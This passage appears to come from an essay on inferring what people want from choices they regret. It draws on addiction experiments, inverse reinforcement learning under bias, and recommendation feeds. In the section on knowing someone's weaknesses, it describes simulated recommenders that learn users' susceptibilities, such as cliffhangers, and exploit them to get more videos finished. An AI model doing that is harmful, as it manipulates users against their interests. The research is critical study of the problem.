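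The experimenters concluded that people who have just had a dose underestimate how strong their craving will be. If so, the price they put on a dose while calm is the less accurate forecast, which is a reason for an AI system not to favour their calm choices. Bernheim and Rangel's addict, who understands his own weakness in the cold mode, would then know more about himself than real addicts do. The experiment had only 13 participants, and they were buying more of their treatment. It shows that craving distorts how people value a dose, but nobody in it had to choose between having a drug and being free of it.

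### Smokers who staked their own money

A person who wants to be free of a drug can show it by making the drug harder or more expensive for himself to take. Economists call this a demand for commitment, and gamblers who ask casinos to ban them show it too. The addict in Becker and Murphy's model would not do this, because he will stop if stopping is part of his plan and otherwise has no reason to penalise himself for carrying on.

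*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested demand for a way to commit to quitting among 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them, picked at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got all their money back. If they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Eighty-three smokers, or 11% of those offered the account, signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of 553 pesos each, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the same period.

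Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test, but the offer still had a lasting effect. At a surprise test after 12 months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9 to 15% had stopped. For a few people, then, a temporary restraint brought their behaviour into lasting agreement with their wish. It is less clear that the money caused the change. Bank staff visited most clients every week to collect deposits, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from those visits. Becker and Murphy could also explain the result through the visits, since they expect a rational addict to try out methods that make quitting less painful, and friendly weekly visits might be one.

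In the same trial's survey, 73% of the smokers who received the offer said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 18% wanted to stop now. An AI system that responded to "I want to stop smoking" by hiding the cigarettes that afternoon would be acting against the present wish of most of the people who said it. Smokers also overestimated how likely they were to quit. In the control group, 56% said they would quit within six months, far more than the 9 to 15% who had stopped after a year. Signing the contract took more commitment than saying yes to a survey, and those who signed were more likely to want to stop now (29%, against 16% of those who turned it down).

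### Drinkers who paid to stay sober

*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports a cleaner test with 229 male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. To qualify, they had to report having about three to nine standard drinks a day. Every evening for three weeks, they visited an office to take a breathalyser test and collect a payment.

Schilbach asked a randomly chosen third of the men to choose how he would pay them for the next six visits. One option rewarded sobriety, paying 120 rupees if the breathalyser read zero and 60 if it did not. The other paid a flat amount. Each man made the choice three times, with a different flat amount each time, and then received one of his choices at random, so he had reason to take all three seriously. The men earned about 300 rupees a day from their work.

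| Flat payment he could have had | Effect of choosing the incentive, if he arrives sober | Effect if he has been drinking | Share who chose the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | gains 30 | loses 30 | about two-thirds |
| 120 rupees | no difference | loses 60 | about half |
| 150 rupees | loses 30 | loses 90 | about a third |

The first row proves little, because a man who expected to be sober most evenings would choose the incentive for the money. In the last row, choosing the incentive loses him at least 30 rupees a visit, whether he drinks or not. If he were sure of staying sober, he could take the flat 150 and stay sober anyway. His choice makes sense only if he expects that he would otherwise drink, and wishes he wouldn't. Schilbach notes that this contradicts Becker and Murphy's model. He told MIT News, "These workers would like to change their behavior in the future."

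Schilbach cannot rule out that the men may have wanted to please the researchers. But they made the choice in three separate weeks, with real money at stake, and the share choosing the incentive stayed the same or rose slightly. If they had first chosen it out of politeness or confusion, that share would probably have fallen. People elsewhere have also been far less willing to pay to restrict their own choices. In an experiment Schilbach cites, 59% of American students would restrict their later choices about when to do a tedious task if it was free, but only 9% would do so if it cost 25 cents. If a wish to look disciplined explained the result in Chennai, it ought to have had a similar effect on the students.

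Men with access to the incentives were 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober, but their total drinking hardly changed, because they mostly put it off until after the visit. They also saved over 50% more money at the office than the control group. Their choice of the incentives shows only that they were willing to pay to make it costly to arrive drunk, though some may also have hoped to drink less overall. An AI system that took this choice as a wish to give up alcohol, and permanently blocked their access to it, would have gone well beyond the evidence. It might also have put them in danger from withdrawal, a risk for which Schilbach screened his participants carefully.

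### For whom the choices mislead

The Chennai drivers drank, but they also paid to make drinking more expensive. Both choices reveal preferences in the economist's sense, and they point in opposite directions. Like the unwilling addict's call to a clinic, the payments are evidence that a count of drinks leaves out, and a machine can miss such evidence because it never offers the choice. On the last day, Schilbach let all the men choose between the incentive and a flat 150 rupees. Among men who had only ever received flat payments, 31% chose the incentive. The share was about 14 percentage points higher among men assigned to the incentive from the start, though this estimate is rough because the groups were small. Experiencing restraint seems to have made men more likely to choose it, and a machine that offers only the drug gives them no such experience.

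Many drug users are probably not compelled to take drugs. Robinson and Berridge, whose theory is about compulsion, point out that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many who abuse drugs in their teens and twenties stop without help in their thirties or forties. They think most users may never become compulsively addicted and may remain able to quit if they choose. Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction may describe these people quite well, and an AI system designed to treat their choices as unreliable would be patronising.

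The premise that addicts' choices conflict with their wishes is much safer for people who pay to restrain themselves and then give in. About a third of the heavy drinkers in Chennai did this, and 11% of the smokers in the Philippines signed a contract that could cost them money. Neither figure can be generalised to all addicts. Schilbach recruited men who were willing to visit an office every day, and fewer than a third of the men his team first approached reached the main experiment. The figures may also miss people who are in conflict but don't expect to give in, or who have failed so often that they see no point in risking money on success. Turning down a commitment is therefore weak evidence that someone is content.

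Even a rough estimate of the share is useful to a machine with no other information. Suppose the machine in the earlier example of 97 evenings out of 100 started from one in three instead of even odds. After a single "no", the probability that the man wishes to stop would be 94% or only 50%, depending on which of that example's two figures for the reliability of his words is right. The machine would learn more by offering him a way to bind himself for the next evening that required him to give something up, and seeing whether he takes it.

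## Inferring what someone wants from choices they regret

A smoker who stakes his own money on quitting gives a machine good evidence of what he wants. Most people never do this, so a machine usually has only their everyday choices as evidence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that tries to infer from such choices both what a person wants and how he goes wrong in pursuing it. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that predicts he will smoke tomorrow will usually be right, but it may still be wrong about what he values.

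### The walk past the donut shop

Alice, the walker in the main example, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route. The route passes a donut shop, and she eats there instead. She has learned nothing about either place since she set out, and the only difference is that the donut shop is now close.

Psychologists and economists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward d steps away at

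value now = full value / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the donut is worth 10 to Alice, the cafe is worth 20, and the cafe is three steps beyond the donut shop.

| Steps to the donut shop | Donut | Cafe | Alice wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 20/7 = 2.86 | the cafe |
| 2 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 20/6 = 3.33 | either |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | the donut |
| 0 | 10 | 20/4 = 5 | the donut |

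Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting instead, in which each step of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. If each step reduced it by 10%, the cafe would be worth 14.6 to Alice at the shop door and the donut 10. Further back, both values would be smaller but in the same ratio, so she would never switch.

Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive*, because she plans as if she will still prefer the cafe when she reaches the shop. Beth is *sophisticated*. She has similar tastes but foresees that she would give in, so, like the drivers in Chennai, she restrains herself in advance, in her case by taking a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour makes sense only if she values the cafe enough. If the cafe is worth 20 to her, a detour of even one step leaves her no better off than eating the donut (20/8 = 2.5). If it is worth 25 and the detour adds two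 steps, the cafe comes to 25/9, or about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for the donut, so she takes the detour.

In the model, Alice's preference reverses for a few minutes and then reverses back, which doesn't quite fit either kind of mismatch between past choices and present wishes. She has not had a lasting change of mind, because the full values she puts on the donut and the cafe never change. She isn't in an inner conflict either, because at the door she simply wants the donut, and the model includes no wish that she didn't. Someone therefore has to decide which of her preferences counts. Evans and colleagues use the full values, 10 and 20, which seems reasonable, though her walk doesn't require that choice.

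### Working backwards from the walk

A machine can observe Alice's route but not her values. On the map that Evans and colleagues used, the donut shop has two branches, and Alice eats at the one further from where she started. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted a donut all along, and she would have reached the cafe if she had wanted to go there and stuck to her plan.

The program considers a large number of possible people. Each has a particular set of values for the restaurants, a value of k, beliefs about which places are open, and a tendency to make random errors. Each is also consistent, naive or sophisticated. For every one of these people, the program calculates how likely he or she would be to take the route it observed, using the noisily rational choice model at each step. It then applies Bayes' rule:

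P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

In the earlier example, where k is 1 and the donut is worth 10, a naive walker sets out for the cafe only if it is worth more than 17.5 (because 17.5/7 = 2.5) and stops at the donut shop only if the cafe is worth less than 40 (because 40/4 = 10). If the walker sets out for the cafe but stops at the donut shop, that is evidence that they value the cafe about two to four times as much as the donut.

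The main rival explanation is that Alice made a mistake. Suppose a consistent donut lover would take her odd route by mistake one time in 20, and a naive cafe lover would take it 12 times in 20. If the program starts from even odds, it will put the odds at 12 to 1 that she prefers the cafe. If donut lovers made this mistake six times in 20, the odds would be only 2 to 1. The conclusion depends on how often the designer expects people to make random mistakes.

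In one of the paper's examples, the same walker makes three trips, two to the donut shop and one to the cafe by Beth's roundabout route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if it assumes that large random errors are rarer. A version that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as a mistake. A probability of 0.59 is a weak basis for choosing for her, but it is a reason for a machine to ask what she wants before ordering her lunch.

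Nobody can check the true preferences of an invented walker, so Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. After seeing the same three trips, 54% of 50 people said she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is some evidence that people do more than count choices, but weaker evidence that they agree with the program's answer.

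In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. But when 71 others saw a single trip with no background, they more often wrote that the walker had a false belief or just liked that particular shop. One suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location." The program also ranked these explanations above temptation. Both people and the program seem to need information about a person before they can recognise a lapse.

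The daily smoker is therefore a harder case than Alice, who provided a clue by passing the nearer branch. If he never takes the equivalent of Beth's detour, he provides no such clue, and the simplest explanation the program can find is that he likes smoking.

### What no amount of watching can settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this difficulty is much more general. They imagine a machine that knows exactly what a person will do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching him. The machine tries to separate his behaviour into his reward function and what they call his *planner*, the rule that turns what he wants into what he does, including all his biases.

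The daily smoker's behaviour is consistent with every reward function, because for each function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from it. Three extreme explanations of his smoking show this.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks whatever gives the most reward at that moment | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He wants every cigarette |
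| Anti-rational: picks whatever gives the least reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He hates every cigarette and always does what he hates |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and smokes by reflex |

All three explanations predict every cigarette he will ever smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not help the machine. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

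Their proof starts from the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function fitting the smoker's behaviour. Applying that planner to that reward function gives his behaviour, and a few more lines can then produce any row of the table, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever he does. Each of the three explanations is at most a few lines longer than the shortest one possible, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude them.

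One sensible explanation of the smoker's behaviour is that he wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings. If the sign of the reward function is reversed and the planner is changed to seek whatever it used to avoid, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the smoker wants to be healthy or wants the exact opposite.

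Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is longer than the three in the table because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a machine that looks for the simplest explanation will pick a silly one. The whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

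The theorem explains why a longer record could not help in the earlier example of a man who took a drug on 97 evenings out of 100. Asking him what he wants does not get round the theorem either, because an anti-rational planner can produce the words "I want to stop" just as it can produce the drug-taking. To learn from his answer, the machine has to assume that people who say this usually mean it.

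That assumption is modest and probably true, but the theorem shows that it has to come from somewhere other than the record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they determine what counts as a mistake. The donut program has several built in. It assumes that walkers may be consistent, naive or sophisticated but never anti-rational, and it treats their full values as what they want.

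### How people manage it

People work out what others want every day, and the others often confirm their guesses, which seems to contradict the theorem. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong answers that evolution has given people similar mental equipment for interpreting one another. If two friends watch a third turn down a cigarette with a sigh, they will both conclude that he wanted it, and he will probably agree, because he interprets himself similarly. All three rely on the same assumptions, which a machine will not have unless it gets them from people.

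A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the same argument would prove that computers have no files. A computer's behaviour doesn't determine how to divide its memory into files, but anyone can define a file as what appears in the file viewer. The commenter suggested similarly defining a person's values by assuming that his actions serve them better than most alternatives would. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from the theorem that people have no real preferences. But the definition still needs an assumption, as Armstrong argued, and this one fails for the daily smoker, who regrets what he usually does.

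Armstrong thinks the shared assumptions work well only in familiar situations and differ somewhat between cultures. Americans, for example, tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to circumstances. Programmers can also build in their own assumptions without noticing. To train a clickbait detector, they have to collect articles that people will click on but don't really want to read, and they use their own judgement to choose them.

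A language model has presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, in which people constantly explain each other's behaviour. It may well interpret the sigh correctly, but its designers still have to decide whether it should act on that interpretation or on what the man usually does.

### When the assumed weakness is the wrong one

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how accurate a designer's theory of human error must be. A machine that assumes people always choose the best option is not guaranteed to learn the right goal if that assumption is even slightly false. The noisily rational model tolerates more error. It still identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best option more often than any other, whatever the exact pattern of errors. Regretted habits break this condition. If Ana would rather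 read but picks up her phone on 80 nights out of 100, the model is not guaranteed to learn that reading is the better option for her.

None of the standard theories is robust to a mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate later proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that even a tiny error in the discount rate can make a machine infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

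Roughly, this happens because some gains and losses cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a machine assumes that a person values tomorrow's rewards at 0.90 of today's. A gain of 900 today followed by a loss of 1,000 tomorrow then adds up to zero, so the machine can add this pair to a reward function without changing any choice it predicts. If the true figure is 0.91, the pair adds up to a loss of 10, which could easily outweigh the things the person cares about.

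These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that deliberately designed biases, even small ones, could produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the theory of how people choose, so improving that theory would steadily improve the results. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown it usually holds.

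Simulations suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot that treated everyone as noisily rational lost far more accuracy from that assumption than from the irrational behaviour itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. The robot inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. When the robot had a correct model of the person's irrationality, the irrational choices sometimes even improved its inferences, much as we can tell from Beth's detour how strongly the donut tempts her.

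A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot is so wrong about the options that it learns the opposite of what the person wants.

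### Two women who never join the gym

Knowing exactly how a person discounts the future may not be enough to infer what she wants, either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. She discounts as Alice does, with k equal to 1. At home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather leave. If she is naive, she joins and never exercises, and if she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* type, who joins and exercises as planned.

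Imagine a second sophisticated woman, who loses only 2 by exercising and later gains only 2. At the gym, exercising is worth −2 + 2/2 = −1 to her, exactly as it is to the first woman. The two behave identically, and if they sometimes choose at random, they do so equally often. But if impatience played no part, joining and exercising would leave the first woman 13 better off (30 − 16 − 1) and the second 1 worse off (2 − 2 − 1). The first might be grateful to a machine that pushed her into going, but the second would be right to find it a nuisance.

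Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment, for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, and that unlimited data does not remove it. A machine could sometimes resolve the ambiguity by changing the environment because, as with the addict, it learns more from a new kind of choice than from more of the old ones. If the benefit of exercise came at the same moment as the effort, the first woman would be keen to exercise and the second would be indifferent.

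Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reached a similar conclusion about people who misjudge how well their choices turn out. Suppose a man has a good evening at his local bar 40% of the time but remembers half of the bad evenings as good. He remembers 70% of his evenings as good, so he behaves just like an unbiased man whose bar is good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that if both men learn from experience in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which of them is biased.

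They also show that a system could detect confirmation bias, in which a person dismisses more bad results the more certain he already is. The system would deliberately cause a run of bad outcomes and see whether he gave up. Few people would agree to be treated this way. The test also detects only mistakes about outcomes, so it could miss a smoker who knows exactly what each cigarette does for him and still regrets it.

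The recent paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with more tractable errors, those people make while they are still learning to get what they want. It gives guarantees for some methods of inferring what they want, and proves that other guarantees are impossible. It assumes that people's choices improve with experience, but a regretted habit may never improve.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes that when chat models are trained on people's judgements, the assumed reliability of each judgement should be adjusted separately. Some earlier methods put less trust in every judgement made in a situation where people tend to be biased, including the judgements of people who had avoided the bias. For the walker with three trips, the paper's approach would mean trusting the trip to the cafe more than the two to the donut shop. That would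 be sensible only if the designer had already decided that the donuts were the mistake.

### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A machine that correctly infers a person's biases can also exploit them. The donut program estimates k to separate Alice's impatience from what she values. A donut company could use the same estimate to decide where to open its next shop.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated systems that recommended one video a day out of 1,000. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences or if it used tricks they were susceptible to, such as cliffhangers. A system given each user's preferences and susceptibilities, and designed only to get videos finished, succeeded about 77% of the time, but on average its users would have been better off doing something else. A system that always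 picked the video the user would most enjoy got only 46% of its videos finished, but its users gained from watching.

Another system started out knowing the users' preferences but not their weaknesses. It did the least harm of the systems that aimed to get users to finish videos, but it did more as it discovered which tricks worked. The size of these effects depends on the payoffs Gorman and Armstrong chose, which assume that the tricks themselves give no pleasure. They conclude that a machine should learn people's values directly, instead of first learning their biases and then deducing their values from their behaviour. By Armstrong's own theorem, the machine would still need people to tell it what counts as a value and what as a weakness.

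## A recommendation feed that cannot see a change of mind

A person whose recommendation feed has stopped offering something can't show a change of mind by choosing it, as an addict can by refusing a drug that a machine offers him. Li gives the example of a news app whose user clicks mostly on New York Times articles and spends less time on those from Fox News. The app drops conservative articles altogether to make room for articles she is more likely to read. She then hears about the dangers of media bias and decides to read the other side. Her feed contains no conservative articles, so she keeps clicking on liberal ones, and her record looks the same as it did before she changed her mind.

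The app learns only from how she responds to what it shows her. When it removed conservative articles, it also stopped collecting the evidence that could have led it to bring them back. Another year of data would not help, because it would contain more clicks on liberal articles and nothing about how she would respond to conservative ones. The app may well have been right about her when it dropped them, but it goes wrong later because it has no way to find out that she has changed.

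Li overstates the problem when she says the app has made it impossible for her to read Fox News. She can visit the Fox News website, and if the app has a search box and learns from searches, she can correct its recommendations by searching. The loop does more damage when people don't know what they are missing. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* points out that platforms usually test content over a few weeks or months, while tastes can develop over ten or twenty years. A style of music that people like only after long exposure would fail such a test, and a feed that dropped it would never record that they could have liked it.

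### One article in twenty

Li's remedy is to require the app to always remain at least 5% uncertain. It would then choose at least one article in every 20 without regard to what it has inferred about her. Engineers call this "exploration".

Suppose she used to click 5% of conservative articles and would now click 50%. Each click on a conservative article multiplies the odds that she has changed by 10 (50/5), and each skip divides them by 1.9 (95/50). If she has changed, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.3 per conservative article on average. Starting from even odds, the app needs to show her an average of about 3.6 conservative articles to reach odds of 20 to 1. Two clicks and two skips, for example, give 28 to 1. If one in 20 of the articles it shows her is conservative, this takes about 72 articles in all, which a keen reader might scroll past in a day or two.

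| How she has changed, and the app's starting odds | Conservative articles needed | Total articles at one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 50% of clicks, even odds | about 4 | about 72 |
| From 5% to 50%, starting from a 1% chance that she has changed | about 9 | about 180 |
| From 5% to 10%, even odds | about 145 | about 2,900 |
| Any change, if the app shows no conservative articles | never reached | never reached |

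The remedy therefore works well for a large change and slowly for a small one. These figures also assume that every reserved slot goes to a conservative article, but Li reserves them for everything the app would otherwise leave out. If only a fifth of the slots went to conservative articles, the figure of 72 articles would rise to about 360.

The rule makes the feed worse for readers who have not changed their minds. If such a reader clicks 60% of the liberal articles and 5% of the others, she will click about 573 of every 1,000 articles she is shown, instead of 600. That is a small loss for a news reader. It is a bigger one for someone who has asked not to see graphic war footage, or who has given up gambling and does not want to scroll past betting tips, so a sensible version of the rule would leave out anything the person has explicitly rejected.

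Li also suggests that an ideal machine would estimate how often people change and explore just enough to keep up. Exploration would then be part of maximising their preferences, so nobody would need to impose it. But a machine that relied on its own records would probably underestimate how often people change, because the loop hides some of those changes. A fixed minimum level of exploration is cruder but doesn't depend on those records.

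Li describes the reader's new wish as a second-order volition, but the remedy of reserving slots works only if she clicks on the articles they show her. Suppose she sincerely wishes she read conservative articles but scrolls past each one. After four skips, the app's estimate of the odds that she has changed falls from even to 1 in 14, because it counts her failure to act on the wish as evidence that she doesn't have it.

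### When more scrolling means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a feed whose users have this kind of inner conflict. They compare it to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. A host who infers that he loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If he had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably be right.

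In the model, a user views one item after another. An impulsive self, called system 1, responds to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. If not, a reflective self, called system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account what system 1 will do. The averages for a session are

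items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested, and W is the value of whatever else she could be doing. The chance that system 2 remains interested after an item is q, and the chance that the item hooks system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the scrolling she does after she has had enough.

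Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She then wants to see five items on average, which together are worth 10 more to her than what else she could have done.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that adjusted only p to maximise viewing would raise it to about 0.91, where she views 15 items and gains nothing overall. If p went any higher, she would quit "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. The platform's managers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the figures.

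The platform could not have detected the problem from session length alone. If it had kept p at 0 and found content that held her interest for longer, with q at 0.9, she would have viewed 10 items worth 20 to her. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.83, she also views 10 items, but they are worth only 5. This can happen even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users better off, because it uses engagement to measure whether it has.

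Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since a gripping video may also be more worth watching. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when the viewer has no inner conflict. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention for an hour when one short video would have answered the question.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to tell which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. A platform could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend, but it should not simply minimise the time they regret, because that is also zero for people who never open the app.

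The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that corrections of this kind always depend on judgements from outside the preferences, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. The judgement here is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong about someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos and disapproves of it only because she thinks she should disapprove.

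### How much phone use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the problem in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use it to set daily limits for each app on their phones. The limits took effect the next day, and most of these participants could not immediately override them. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

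Demand for commitment was much higher here than among the smokers in the Philippines, only 11% of whom signed up, though a phone limit is a much smaller sacrifice than a forfeited deposit. The surveys also encouraged participants to set limits matching the screen time they said was ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

In a separate test, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes lower. So people's phone use today depends partly on their use last month. Participants predicted this effect correctly but hardly acted on it. When they learned that payments were coming, they cut down in advance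 only 12% as much as fully forward-looking people would have, which is evidence against Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction.

Allcott and colleagues combined both tests in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song), reports large differences between people. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A platform that assumed everyone was using it more than they wanted to would annoy a large share of its users.

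People can also overuse something and still gain from having it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its users. Paying participants to cut down improved their concentration but had no clear effect on their happiness, anxiety or depression. The experiment ran in 2020, at the start of the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the 31% may not apply to feeds today.

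### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Limits reduce how long people scroll but don't change what they see. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried changing the recommendations instead. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained separate models to predict the two answers. Then 6,488 new participants said which of 42 articles they felt inclined to read now or save for later. Using only these responses, the models recommended one article to each participant, chosen for either their actual or their ideal preferences, except in a control group that received a random article.

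The two models made different recommendations for 2,504 people. The actual-preference model was more likely to suggest content about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
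| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People offered the ideal-preference articles also said they would pay 19% more for the service. These results count against Li's claim that a machine cannot learn about desires people haven't acted on. Once some people had described their ideals, the models could predict other people's ideals without asking them.

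The readers enjoyed the tempting articles more, unlike the cocaine users, who kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't feel. Choosing for the readers therefore meant trading enjoyment against a sense of having spent the time well. The experiment also involved a single article, which everyone had to read whether they had chosen it or not, and people said what they would pay without having to pay it. Someone who says finance tips left her better off may just believe that they should have. It would take months of real use to find out whether people would stay with a feed that kept recommending such tips.

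### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

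Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose were much angrier (0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but the political tweets it chose were not what people said they wanted. The study does not show that the ranking failed its users generally.

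Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. This list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It removed hostility towards the user's own side but left hostility towards opponents about as common as before. Li's reader says in general that she wants to read conservatives, but she might say no to most of their articles if asked about each one. A feed ranked by those answers could then drop the articles as thoroughly as one ranked by her clicks. The result is tentative because each list drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, and a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side.

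The mismatch persisted after Twitter became X. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with their stated values and traced the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

### Pressing "not interested"

A person who has changed her mind might expect to be able to correct the feed. *Does This Button Work?* describes how Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether this works on YouTube in 2022 with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected video.

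Tubefilter (2022) reports that 39% of the recommendations checked were bad when users gave no signal. "Dislike" and "not interested" each reduced this to 35%, removing the video from the viewing history reduced it to 28%, and "don't recommend channel" reduced it to 22%. Even the most effective control prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations. Removing a video from the history did more than clicking "not interested", which suggests that recorded behaviour counted for more than a direct statement of disinterest, though Mozilla could not see how YouTube used either signal.

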